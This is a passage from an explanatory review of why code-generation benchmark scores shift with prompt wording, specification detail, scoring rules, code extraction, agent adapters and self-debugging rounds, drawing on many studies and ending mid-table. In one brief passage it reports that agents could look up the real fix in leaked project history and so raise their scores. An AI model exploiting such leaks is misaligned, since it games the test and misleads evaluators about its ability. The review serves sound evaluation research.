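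Across the 14 models, the correlation between performance and stability was −0.43 (p = 0.12). Ma and colleagues conclude that the two are largely independent, but with so few models, the result is also compatible with a moderate tendency for better models to be less stable. That tendency wouldn't necessarily mean that better models understand requests less reliably, since a weak model can be very stable by failing the same problems regardless of phrasing.

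A model can also look less sensitive to wording when it has seen the problems before. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) altered prompts with typos, synonyms and paraphrases and measured how much the structure of the resulting programs changed. The programs changed least for old problems from the coding site LeetCode, which the four models had probably seen in training. They changed more for problems published after the training data ended, and most for 22 tasks the researchers wrote themselves. Programs for those 22 tasks were only about 70% similar even when the prompts were identical and the temperature was 0. A benchmark whose problems appeared in the training data can therefore understate how much wording matters on new work. The experiment doesn't show how scores would change, because the researchers didn't check whether the programs were correct.

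### More detail in the specification

Zi and colleagues measured how scores change as a description grows from nothing to a full account of the solution. They used HumanEval and 120 problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. Half of the ParEval problems involve OpenMP, a system for dividing work among processor cores. For each problem, GPT-4.1 used the original prompt and the reference solution to describe step by step how the function works. A smaller model then condensed this description to lengths from 10 to 200 words. The researchers also made versions with random paragraphs or blocks of sentences removed.

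They tested eight models from the Qwen and Llama families. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with one greedy attempt per problem.

| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the function signature | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Original benchmark text | 86.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full description | 86.0% | 96.7% |

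On HumanEval, the full description was no better than the original text, which suggests that the original already contains about as much detail as this model can use. On the OpenMP problems, the full description raised the score by 30 points. The signature alone was also more useful there, possibly because names such as `prefixSum` identify a well-known operation.

The 30-point gain doesn't show how far the original OpenMP prompts understated the model's ability, because the full descriptions came from the reference solutions. Zi and colleagues made sure the descriptions didn't contain the complete code, but they instructed GPT-4.1 to include every detail of the function. They also edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 OpenMP descriptions until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could reach the required pass rate, so that model's 96.7% partly reflects how they built the test.

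The result is better evidence about where the model fails. The model could turn a detailed plan into working parallel code for nearly every problem, so it knew the syntax. Its failures with the original prompts must have come mostly from an incomplete specification or from not finding a suitable algorithm. A user can complete a specification without solving the problem, for example by adding what the function should do with an empty list, but writing out the algorithm already solves much of the problem.

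To see which details mattered, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label the contents of the summaries. Longer summaries more often specified the inputs and outputs, explained how to handle unusual cases and broke the solution into steps. These are plausible reasons for the higher scores, but nobody tested their effects separately.

More text doesn't always help. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved about ten fewer HumanEval problems with the full description than with the 200-word summary. This could be chance, since there was only one attempt per problem and one summary at each length. But *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) also reports improvements from prompts with less information. It covers HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and treats removing a constraint separately from vague wording and typing errors. Other studies often group all three as "bad prompts".

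### Reasoning first, worked examples and automatic prompt search

The clearest comparison of the remaining changes comes from a study that didn't test coding. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) used five prompting methods to test six models on seven benchmarks from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a general suite from Stanford. HELM's public leaderboards usually test every model with the same fixed prompt. Three of the seven benchmarks cover general reasoning, science and school mathematics, and four cover medicine.

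The average score was 60.5% with HELM's own prompt, which calls for an answer without reasoning, and 61.4% with the same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a software framework for building prompts. An instruction to reason step by step raised it to 66.2%. The other two methods search automatically for a better prompt. One tries sets of up to three worked examples, built from training questions the model answered correctly, and the other also tries new wordings of the instruction. The average across these two methods was 66.3%, so almost all of the gain came from reasoning.

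If each model uses the method that suits it best, the average gain over HELM's prompt is about 6 points. The gain was 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, and 2.3 points for o3 Mini, the only one the researchers ran in a reasoning mode. o3 Mini scored slightly higher without the instruction to reason (73.2%) than with it (72.7%). A prompt without this instruction probably understates ability much less for models that reason anyway.

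The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 81.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0% with HELM's prompt. When each model used its best method, GPT-4o scored 90.7% and Gemini 84.2%. Only GPT-4o's lead is well outside the margins of error. On a medical calculation benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13 points behind o3 Mini to 0.6 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 3 points on each score. That the gap disappeared is solid evidence that the prompt matters, but the new order could easily be due to chance.

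Automatic search can also make a prompt worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult reasoning questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with HELM's prompt and 56.5% with the prompt from the more elaborate search. The search had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark.

How well these results carry over to programming is uncertain. Several models improved most on the medical calculations, which need several intermediate steps, while scores on a task of finding errors in clinical notes hardly changed for most models. By analogy, written reasoning would probably help more with contest problems that need a plan than with one-line functions such as `incr_list`, but Aali and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test worked examples without reasoning, so the tiny gain from adding examples after reasoning doesn't show what examples would do in a prompt that asks only for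 code.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring, and that the models are fairly stable. They ran seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks of science, general knowledge, reading and mathematics. Where possible, they scored the answers both with the usual fixed rules and with a second language model, which judged whether each one matched the correct answer in meaning.

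The difference was sometimes large. With fixed rules, Gemma-2's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. The judge also raised agreement between rankings of the four open models from about 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

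Misread answers may not account for all of this. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the fixed rule compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, while the judge read an answer that the model had written out, so the model's task also differed between the two methods.

The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, are more relevant to code because both methods score written answers there. The rule-based scorer simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in many forms. Agreement between rankings was about 0.96 with either method, so a carefully written program can be as robust as a judge.

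A model's answers to individual questions can change with the template even when its average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. These changes go in both directions, so they largely cancel out in an average over many questions.

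Running code against tests works much like the MATH scorer, because any program that returns the right values passes. The argument about rigid scoring is therefore much weaker for code that reaches the tests. The argument also doesn't apply to changes in how much detail the prompt gives, because added information changes what the model has to work from.

The results of Pan and colleagues partly fit the argument. Their rankings were least stable on defect detection, where models chose between labelled options and could write no more than 30 tokens. A model that began with an explanation could reach the limit before it answered. Many scores on this task were also close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve if half of the functions had defects, and models that all score near the guessing rate can easily change order.

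But test-writing scores also moved a lot. CodeLlama-13B, for example, fell from 0.78 to 0.46. The researchers checked samples of the replies by hand and corrected the few faults they found in the program that extracts the answers. They left in the rare failures where a model wrote the wrong labels around its answer. Misread answers probably explain some of the remaining sensitivity, but there is no good reason to think they explain all of it.

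### Finding the code in the reply

Before any test can run, a program has to extract the code from the reply. The original HumanEval procedure joins the reply to the prompt and cuts the reply off at the next top-level statement. This suits models that only continue text, but it can fail with models trained for conversation.

A model can solve a problem and still score zero because of how it formats the answer. If a chat model answers the `incr_list` problem with a polite sentence followed by the complete, correct function, the combined file fails before any test runs, because the sentence isn't valid Python. If the model leaves out the sentence, the cut-off rule may still remove the function, because the function starts with a top-level `def`. A model that returns only the body, as Zi and colleagues' prompt requires, can fail by leaving out the indentation, because Python then finds a `return`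 outside any function.

Extraction failures can also look like sensitivity to the prompt. If a new wording makes the model put its code after an explanation, and the extractor looks for code at the start, the score falls even though the programs are just as good. Pan and colleagues warn that extraction code from an older benchmark may not work with new models or altered templates. Anyone comparing prompts should therefore read a sample of the failed replies under each one before drawing conclusions about the model.

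### When the agent and the benchmark don't fit together

Evaluating an agent also requires an adapter, the software that connects the harness to the benchmark. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Claw-SWE-Bench* with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The benchmark has 350 SWE-bench-style tasks in eight programming languages. Its scoring program accepts only a patch, but OpenClaw normally finishes with a message to the user, so the adapter has to make sure the scoring program receives a patch.

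The researchers compared two adapters, both using the model GLM 5.1. With the minimal adapter, the agent OpenClaw received the issue and had to write the patch as text in its final reply. Such a patch lists the lines to remove and add, with line numbers and some unchanged lines around them, and a small mistake in any of these can make the whole patch unusable. With the full adapter, OpenClaw edited the project's files directly, and the evaluation program then used the version-control system Git to find the changes.

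In the June 2026 version of the paper, OpenClaw solved 67 tasks (19.1%) with the minimal adapter and 257 (73.4%) with the full one. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches couldn't be applied to their target files, so those repairs were never tested. With the full adapter, this happened in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

Comparing only the usable patches gives a rough estimate of how much the patch format mattered. About 108 of the 350 patches from the minimal adapter were usable, and 67 of those (62%) solved the task. The corresponding rate for the full adapter is about 74%, so the difference between the adapters shrinks from 54 points to about 12. The comparison is imperfect because the usable patches may have come from easier tasks that needed shorter edits.

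The full adapter also prepared the workspace, used a more detailed prompt and removed stray files from the patch. Zheng and colleagues present the result as a test of the whole adapter, so it can't show exactly how much each part contributed. But it does show that a model and agent able to solve nearly three-quarters of the tasks can score just 19.1%.

The same paper compares five harnesses, all with full adapters. They scored from 60.9% to 73.4% with GLM 5.1, and from 38.6% to 66.0% with the cheaper Qwen 3.6-flash. The prompt, time limit and scoring were the same, but each harness needed some of its own adapter code, and each combination ran only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite the 19.1% and 73.4% results as a reason to suspect that comparisons between harnesses partly measure how well someone connected them.

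Liu and Han found a smaller failure of this type in their own experiments. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two other harnesses on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 34 of its attempts, the model's reply was cut off at the maximum length, and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. All but one of those attempts failed. Claude Code had 52 attempts with cut-off replies, but it prompted the model to continue. When the researchers raised OpenCode's limit and repeated the affected tasks, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86. This suggests that the length limit was a cause, although the improvement was not statistically significant.

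A faulty connection can also raise a score. Zheng and colleagues found that some of the benchmark's environments contained later versions of the project, so an agent could look up the real fix in the project's history. After they removed those versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score on the 300 tasks in languages other than Python fell from 84.7% to 76.7%, while GPT 5.5's fell by about one point or less. Evaluators who look for technical faults only after a disappointing result would miss errors like this one.

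### Is following a format part of coding ability?

Evaluators disagree about whether a correct program in the wrong format should count as a failure. METR's guidelines classify a correct answer rejected by the scoring program as a spurious failure, and recommend fixing it. Pan and colleagues counted replies with the wrong labels as failures because they judged that the model hadn't followed its instructions well enough.

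Whether following a format counts as part of coding ability depends on what the format is needed for. A function must have the right name, arguments and return value to work with the programs that call it, so one that prints the median instead of returning it is wrong. A label around the answer usually matters only for the benchmark's own scoring. Writing patches by hand is closer to adding a label, because programmers edit files and let Git produce the patch. OpenClaw's 19.1% is therefore poor evidence of how well it repairs software with GLM 5.1, though it would still be a sensible forecast for a company whose product requires the model to write patches as text.

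Getting the labels wrong is a real weakness that can make a model unreliable inside a larger system. A capable programmer would arguably get them right, and correcting them may hide the weakness. But a single score can't distinguish a model that writes bad code from one that formats good code badly. Evaluators can report the share of unusable replies alongside the score, as Zheng and colleagues did for patches.

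An extractor can also be too forgiving. It can remove an explanation or restore lost indentation without changing what the program does, but adding a forgotten `import` statement hides an error that the user would have run into. If a reply contains several versions of a function and the extractor keeps whichever one passes the hidden tests, the model has had several attempts, and the result is no longer pass@1.

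## What each additional self-debugging round adds

Self-debugging rounds can raise a score by more than most changes to the prompt's wording, but nearly all of the increase comes in the first few rounds. Researchers saw this pattern in 2023 and again with newer models. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because self-debugging corrects formatting faults and misunderstandings as well as programming errors.

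### Self-Debugging

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents Self-Debugging, a method they first described in 2023. Each turn has up to three steps: the model writes a program, explains it in words, and receives feedback on whether it is correct. The feedback comes from running tests or, where there are none, from the model's own judgment. The loop stops when the feedback is positive or after ten turns.

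One study compared four kinds of feedback. Simple feedback is a fixed sentence telling the model that the program is wrong. Test feedback adds the failed test and the value the program returned. The other two kinds add text that the model writes itself, either a line-by-line explanation of the program or a trace, in which it works out the program's execution step by step without seeing the real values.

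In one example, the model translated a C++ function into Python. Dividing two whole numbers in C++ drops the fraction, but Python's `/` keeps it, so the translated function returned 1.8 where the test expected 1. When the prompt included that result, the model changed `/` to `//`, which drops the fraction.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on 560 such translations and on 500 MBPP problems. For MBPP, the model could see only one of each problem's three tests. Codex here is OpenAI's code model of that period, not the later agent of the same name.

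| Feedback | Codex, translation | GPT-4, translation | Codex, MBPP | GPT-4, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Simple | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test and trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

The paper's summary gives 12 points as the largest gain, but GPT-4 gained 13.1 points on translation. About three-quarters of Codex's translation gain came with simple feedback, which tells the model only whether its program is wrong. Most of GPT-4's gain came only when the prompt included test results. Adding explanations or traces to the test results helped little, and traces sometimes lowered the score.

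Most of the benefit disappeared when the models had to judge their own code without seeing the results of running it. GPT-3.5 stayed at 89.1% on translation and GPT-4 rose by about one point at most. With simple feedback, Codex fell from 61.4% to 57.6% on MBPP. A score can fall in this setting because the model may break a correct program while trying to repair it, which can't happen in a loop that stops as soon as the hidden tests pass.

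Most successful repairs took at most three of the ten turns. On a benchmark of database queries, turns after the first changed the score by at most 0.1 points.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also found that in about two-thirds of successful repairs, the first program had run but returned the wrong output, often because of a small mistake. More than a tenth of the faulty MBPP programs needed only a different argument order or the right argument types. A short problem description may not specify either, so some of these programs probably failed because the model guessed the order or types wrong.

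### Four repair rounds with seven models

Olausson and colleagues found that weaker models often gained nothing from repairing their own code. Arimbur later tested whether this still held for newer models, using four Llama models from Meta, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had up to four repair rounds at temperature 0.

All seven models improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The table shows the percentage of problems some of the models had solved by the end of each round.

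| Model and benchmark | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HumanEval | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HumanEval | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, HumanEval | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MBPP | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 30.0 |
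| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 16.0 |

The first repair round added the most for every model. Two rounds gave between 76% and 95% of the four-round gain, depending on the model and benchmark.

A gain in points is a poor measure of how good a model is at repair, because it also depends on how many problems the model failed at first. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gained 9.8 points on HumanEval, or 16 problems each. But Llama had initially failed 54 problems and Flash only 22, so Llama repaired 30% of its failures and Flash repaired 73%. Qwen3 32B had the smallest gain of the seven models but repaired 40% of its failures, a higher share than Llama.

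The number of rounds can also change which model ranks first. On MBPP, Flash ranked sixth of the seven models after the first attempt and first after one repair round.

Every model improved more on MBPP. Arimbur suggests that lower starting scores left more room for improvement and that errors in short programs are easier to diagnose. Messages from the hidden tests may also help by supplying details that MBPP descriptions often leave out.

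### Which errors the models repaired

Arimbur sorted the failures by the type of error Python reported. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the code refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of failed assertions, in which the code runs but returns a wrong answer. On MBPP, they repaired about 63% of failed assertions.

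A name error identifies the missing name. If the cause is a forgotten import, the model can fix it without reconsidering its method. A failed assertion may show only that one answer was wrong, and the model then has to find the flaw in its reasoning. Models repair failed assertions least often, and these were also the most common type of first failure, so they matter most for the final score.

These percentages don't isolate the effect of the error message, because different errors probably occur on problems of different difficulty. A model may leave out an import on an easy task that it would otherwise have solved, while wrong answers are likely to be more common on hard tasks. Some of the difference between 77% and 45% could therefore come from problem difficulty.

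Results across rounds varied widely from problem to problem. On one, Llama 3.1 8B gave three wrong answers in a row before finding a correct solution in round 3. On another, all five of its attempts gave wrong answers. Llama 4 Maverick produced a wrong answer, then a name error, then two more wrong answers, and finally a program that ran out of time. On at least two HumanEval problems, all seven models failed.

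### Starting scores that are too low

Gemini 2.5 Pro is Google's larger and more capable model, but it solved 73.2% of HumanEval before self-debugging, against 86.6% for Flash and 82.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Arimbur attributes the low score partly to the long passages of reasoning in Pro's replies, which sometimes interfered with the program that extracted the function. Pro then had the largest gain of the seven models.

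Extraction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Code mixed with stray text would usually cause a syntax error, but Arimbur reports that wrong answers were the most common first failure for all seven models.

A second experiment shows the effect more directly. Qwen3 32B can work with or without written reasoning, and Arimbur switched the reasoning off in the main comparison. With reasoning on, the model's first-attempt score fell from 87.8% to 75.0%, because long reasoning passages ended up in the code and caused syntax errors. Its repair gain rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but its final score fell from 92.7% to 89.0%. Most of the additional gain came from repairing errors that the protocol had caused, so it doesn't show that reasoning made Qwen3 almost three times as good at debugging.

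*The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025), a study of 18 models, shows the same pattern. Over five repair attempts on HumanEval, Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 83.5% to 93.3%, and a reasoning version rose from 59.1% to 81.1%. Adnan and Kuhn think the reasoning version started lower because its replies were harder to parse, but they also treat its larger gain as a sign of better debugging. The repair rates don't support that, since the reasoning version repaired 36 of its 67 failures (54%) and the standard version repaired 16 of 27 (59%).

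Arimbur's strangest starting score is Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0% in a small trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, started at 10%. After the repair rounds, Flash had solved 16% and Llama 12%. Arimbur attributes Flash's zero to the difficulty of the problems and to their input and output format. Many contest problems require a program that reads its input and prints the answer, but the study's standard prompt tells the model to complete a function. A correct function that never reads the input would fail every test.

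*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on these models, reports that Flash solved 59.3% of LiveCodeBench problems from the first months of 2025, with a single attempt at each. Arimbur used different problems and settings, so the scores needn't match. But a model that solves more than half of one set is very unlikely to fail all 50 problems in another for lack of ability, especially when 18 are rated easy. Even the 16% after repair is probably far below what Flash could do with a suitable prompt.

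Some of the repair gain in these experiments therefore comes from correcting spurious failures, which evaluators should fix before they count anything, according to METR's guidelines. A repair loop is an inefficient and unreliable way to fix them. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, tested a system that allows up to five repair attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it solved 80.7% of MBPP when the prompt gave the function's name and arguments, and 17.3% when it didn't. The researchers read the failures and found functions whose names didn't match those in the tests, often regardless of whether the logic was right. Adding one line with the name and arguments to the prompt raised the score by 63 points, a gain that up to five rounds of repair had not achieved.

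A low starting score can also make a model's repairs appear to use fewer tokens per point gained. Arimbur divides the tokens each model used on HumanEval by the points it gained and ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first, at about 9,500 tokens per point. That figure leaves out Pro's internal reasoning, which would bring its total to about 994,000 tokens, or 58,000 per point, and rank it last of the seven models. Pro's unusually large gain also lowers its tokens per point, and part of that gain came from the extraction problem.

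### Changing the repair prompt

Arimbur's main experiment used a minimal repair prompt, with no instruction to explain or reason. Arimbur also compared it with two other prompts on HumanEval, allowing up to two repair rounds. One instructed the model to explain the bug in a sentence or two before fixing it. The other instructed it to reason step by step about what the error meant, what caused it and how to fix it.

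Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points with step-by-step repair and 6.7 with the minimal prompt. Arimbur reports the 5.5-point difference as the benefit of the better prompt. But in the main experiment, the same model had already gained 7.9 points in two rounds with the same minimal prompt. The table compares the two minimal runs with the step-by-step run for the three models that have all of them.

| Model | Repair prompt | Solved at round 0 | Solved after two rounds | Failures repaired |
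|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minimal, main experiment | 67.1% | 75.6% | 14 of 54 |
| | Minimal, prompt comparison | 65.9% | 75.6% | 16 of 56 |
| | Step by step | 65.9% | 77.4% | 19 of 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Minimal, main experiment | 82.9% | 90.9% | 13 of 28 |
| | Minimal, prompt comparison | 81.1% | 87.8% | 11 of 31 |
| | Step by step | 84.1% | 96.3% | 20 of 26 |
| Qwen3 32B | Minimal, main experiment | 87.8% | 92.1% | 7 of 20 |
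| | Minimal, prompt comparison | 87.8% | 91.5% | 6 of 20 |
| | Step by step | 89.6% | 97.0% | 12 of 17 |

The two minimal runs of Llama 3.3 70B ended five problems apart under the same protocol. In the three runs of the prompt comparison, scores differed even at round 0, before the repair prompt could have any effect. The model started at 81.1%, 82.9% and 84.1%. Temperature 0 should give the same output every time, but Arimbur used the model through a commercial service, Groq, and suspects that the service ran slightly different versions in different sessions.

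Arimbur measures each run's gain from its own starting score to allow for chance differences in those scores. The gains still vary, because luck also affects which failures a model repairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the step-by-step prompt's advantage shrinks from 5.5 points to 4.3 when the comparison is with the minimal run from the main experiment.

The variation matters more for another of Arimbur's conclusions, that stronger models benefit more from the better prompt. In the prompt comparison, step-by-step repair fixed three more problems than the minimal prompt for the 8B model, nine more for the 70B model and six more for Qwen3. Measured against the main experiment instead, the advantages are five, seven and five. Differences this small across three models can't establish a trend.

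The claim that written reasoning helps has better support. For all three models, step-by-step repair fixed more problems than either minimal run, and the short-explanation prompt fell between the other two prompts. For Qwen3, the minimal runs differed by at most one repair, while step-by-step repair fixed about twice as many problems. However, each model had only one step-by-step run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The longer replies also use more tokens, which a comparison at equal compute would have to count.

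### Ten repair steps

Four rounds may be too few to tell whether a curve has flattened. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed ten in *Is Three the Magic Number?*. They tested four existing repair tools and a plain loop that imitates a person pasting errors into a chat. They ran each with three inexpensive models (Gemma-4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4o-mini), always at a temperature of 0.2. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages.

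They report the relative improvement at each step, averaged over the three models. For example, a rise from 30% to 33% of tasks completed is a relative improvement of 10%. The table shows some of the steps.

| Tool and task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, writing tests for Java projects | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
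| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR, HumanEval | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, MBPP | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four steps give most of the achievable gain. The share reached after three steps varies by tool. Multiplying together the average improvements from each step gives a rough estimate of the total gain. By that estimate, LDB had about 95% of its ten-step gain after three steps, while INTERVENOR had about two-thirds after three steps and four-fifths after four. INTERVENOR's total gain was small, though, so the last third amounts to a few HumanEval problems.

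Relative improvement exaggerates the gains of tools that start with low scores. The largest relative improvement in the study, 871%, came at the first step of a second OpenCodeInterpreter setup that left the tests out of the initial prompt. It mostly reflects how poorly the first attempts scored.

Within each tool, the three models' curves had similar shapes and moved closer together with each step. With LDB, Qwen3.5 started near 30% and Gemma-4 near 85%, and both levelled off at roughly the same point. Kiecker and colleagues infer that the design of the tool and its feedback matter more for repair than the choice of model. The evidence is thin because all three models are inexpensive and the researchers didn't repeat every run. They also found that moving a tool to a new model often meant rewriting its prompts and the code that reads the replies. Qwen3.5's low start with LDB might therefore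 be another formatting problem that the repair steps fixed.

Studies need to state and justify their limit on repair rounds, because stopping after one round rather than ten can change both the models' scores and the gaps between them.

### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn tried to describe the flattening with a single number. They start from the success rate of each attempt among the problems still unsolved. If $N_i$ problems remain before attempt i and the model solves $S_i$ of them, the rate is

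$$I_i = \frac{S_i}{N_i}$$

This is more informative than the running total, which can flatten simply because few problems are left. They then fit an exponential curve to the rates,

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

where t is the number of the attempt, $E_0$ is the success rate of the first attempt (t = 0), and λ is the decay rate. The success rate halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. The Debugging Decay Index consists of $E_0$, λ, a measure of how well the curve fits, and the number of attempts after which the rate has dropped by some chosen percentage.

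For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, $E_0$ is 76.2% and λ is 0.462, so the rate halves every 1.5 attempts. On this curve, the model should repair 48.0% of its failures in the first round, 30.2% of the remaining ones in the second, and 19.0% in the third, falling to about 7.5% in the fifth. These rates imply that it solves 94.3% of the problems within six attempts. The measured figure was 94.2%.

The curve fitted well for 13 of the 18 models, with R² (the share of the variation the curve accounts for) of at least 0.9. Each fit has at most six points, and the first is usually much higher than the rest, so many steeply falling curves would have a high R². The index has no decay rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, because it started at 93.9% and solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit.

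A more serious problem is that the index starts from the success rate of the first attempt, which the pseudocode in the appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index* assigns to $E_0$. The index therefore compares a model's success at writing programs for the whole benchmark with its success at repairing the ones it got wrong. The journal version, *Measuring and mitigating debugging effectiveness decay in code language models*, states that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. Part of that loss comes from measuring the first attempt on all problems and later attempts only on the failed ones.

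A low decay rate (λ) is therefore not a reliable sign of a good debugger. An early Mistral model has a lower λ than Phi-4 (0.53 versus 0.77, both with excellent fits), but it repaired 35% of its failures (40 of 115), while Phi-4 repaired 59%. Mistral's rate falls slowly mainly because it starts at only 30%.

### Why a flat curve marks the limit of one loop

The share of remaining failures that a model repairs can fall from round to round even if the model never gets worse at debugging. Suppose a model fails 100 problems. In each round it has an 80% chance of repairing any of the first 50 and a 5% chance of repairing any of the others, and these chances never change. It will repair about 42.5% of the failures in round 1, 18.0% of the remainder in round 2, 8.2% in round 3 and 5.7% in round 4. The rate drops because hard problems make up more of the remainder after each round. A falling rate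 is therefore not enough to show that the model has lost ability, for example by becoming confused by its own failed code.

The loop itself can also prevent progress. Arimbur's repair prompt contains only the latest code and its error, not earlier attempts. If a model at temperature 0 returns the same faulty function twice in a row, it receives the same prompt again and gives the same reply, apart from any variation in the service that runs the model. The remaining rounds then add nothing, even if the model could solve the problem immediately with a different prompt.

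Different prompts led to higher scores. With the minimal prompt, Qwen3 32B reached 92.7% in round 3 and gained nothing in round 4. With step-by-step repair, it reached 97.0% after one round. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% after four minimal rounds and 96.3% after two step-by-step rounds. Chance accounts for some of these differences, but both models could clearly do better than their minimal-prompt scores. In Arimbur's comparison, even the small Llama 3.1 8B solved slightly more problems with five fresh attempts than with the whole repair loop.

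Adnan and Kuhn tested the limit by restarting the loop partway through. Each model still had six attempts in total, but at a point chosen from its decay curve, they deleted the failed code and the errors and gave it only the original problem. Llama 3.1 8B solved 72.6% of HumanEval in an unbroken loop and 82.3% with the restart, a difference of 16 problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 84.1% to 92.1%.

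The restart didn't always help. The researchers tried two restart points for each of nine models, one after the success rate should have halved and one after it should have dropped by 80%. All nine models solved more problems with the later restart, some only one or two more, but two models solved one fewer with the earlier restart. The researchers didn't compare these points with arbitrary ones, so the results are better evidence for restarting in general than for using the index to choose when to restart.

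## What the feedback in a repair round reveals

Suppose a model must write a function named `average_score` that returns the average of a list of scores as a whole number. The problem description doesn't specify how to round. The model's first version rounds down, so it returns 3 for `[3, 4]`, whose average is 3.5. The hidden tests require 4, so the code fails. The model's ability to fix the code in the next round depends on the information it receives about this failure.

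The table orders the sources of feedback by how much they disclose about the hidden tests and the solution.

| Source of feedback | What the model learns in this example |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, so it can only write the function again |
| Its own review | Whatever it notices on rereading, perhaps that the rounding rule is missing |
| Tests it wrote | Whether the code matches its own reading of the description |
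| Public example tests | The correct output for the published examples, which helps only if one of them has a fractional average |
| Hidden tests, pass or fail | That the code is wrong somewhere |
| Hidden tests, full error message | That `[3, 4]` should give 4 |
| A reviewer who has the solution | Possibly the rounding rule itself |

A public example can contain more detail than a pass or fail result from the hidden tests, but it reveals nothing about those tests because everyone who attempts the problem has the example from the start.

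More detailed feedback doesn't always lead to more repairs. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models one round to repair each of 572 faulty programs. When the feedback was only a fixed sentence saying that the code was wrong, the models repaired 53.1% on average. With details of the failed tests, they repaired 57.9%. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, review the faulty code. The repair rate was 62.9% when the reviewer had seen the solution. When it hadn't, the rate was 48.8%, lower than with the fixed sentence, so a mistaken review can be worse than feedback with no detail.

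Even just telling the models that a program was faulty helped them, because every program in the set was faulty. In real use, someone first has to find out whether a program is faulty. The task was also easier in one respect than repairing the models' own code, because the researchers had planted many of the errors in correct solutions.

### Repairing a bug or completing the specification

If the model sees the full error message for `average_score`, it can change the function to return 4 for `[3, 4]`. The description says nothing about rounding, so rounding down was a reasonable reading, and the error message supplied a missing requirement. If the description had said to round halves up, the same change would have fixed a bug. The score rises by one problem in both cases.

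One expected value doesn't settle the rule either. The table shows what four common rounding rules return for three lists.

| Rule | `[3, 4]`, average 3.5 | `[2, 3]`, average 2.5 | `[3, 3, 4]`, average 3.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
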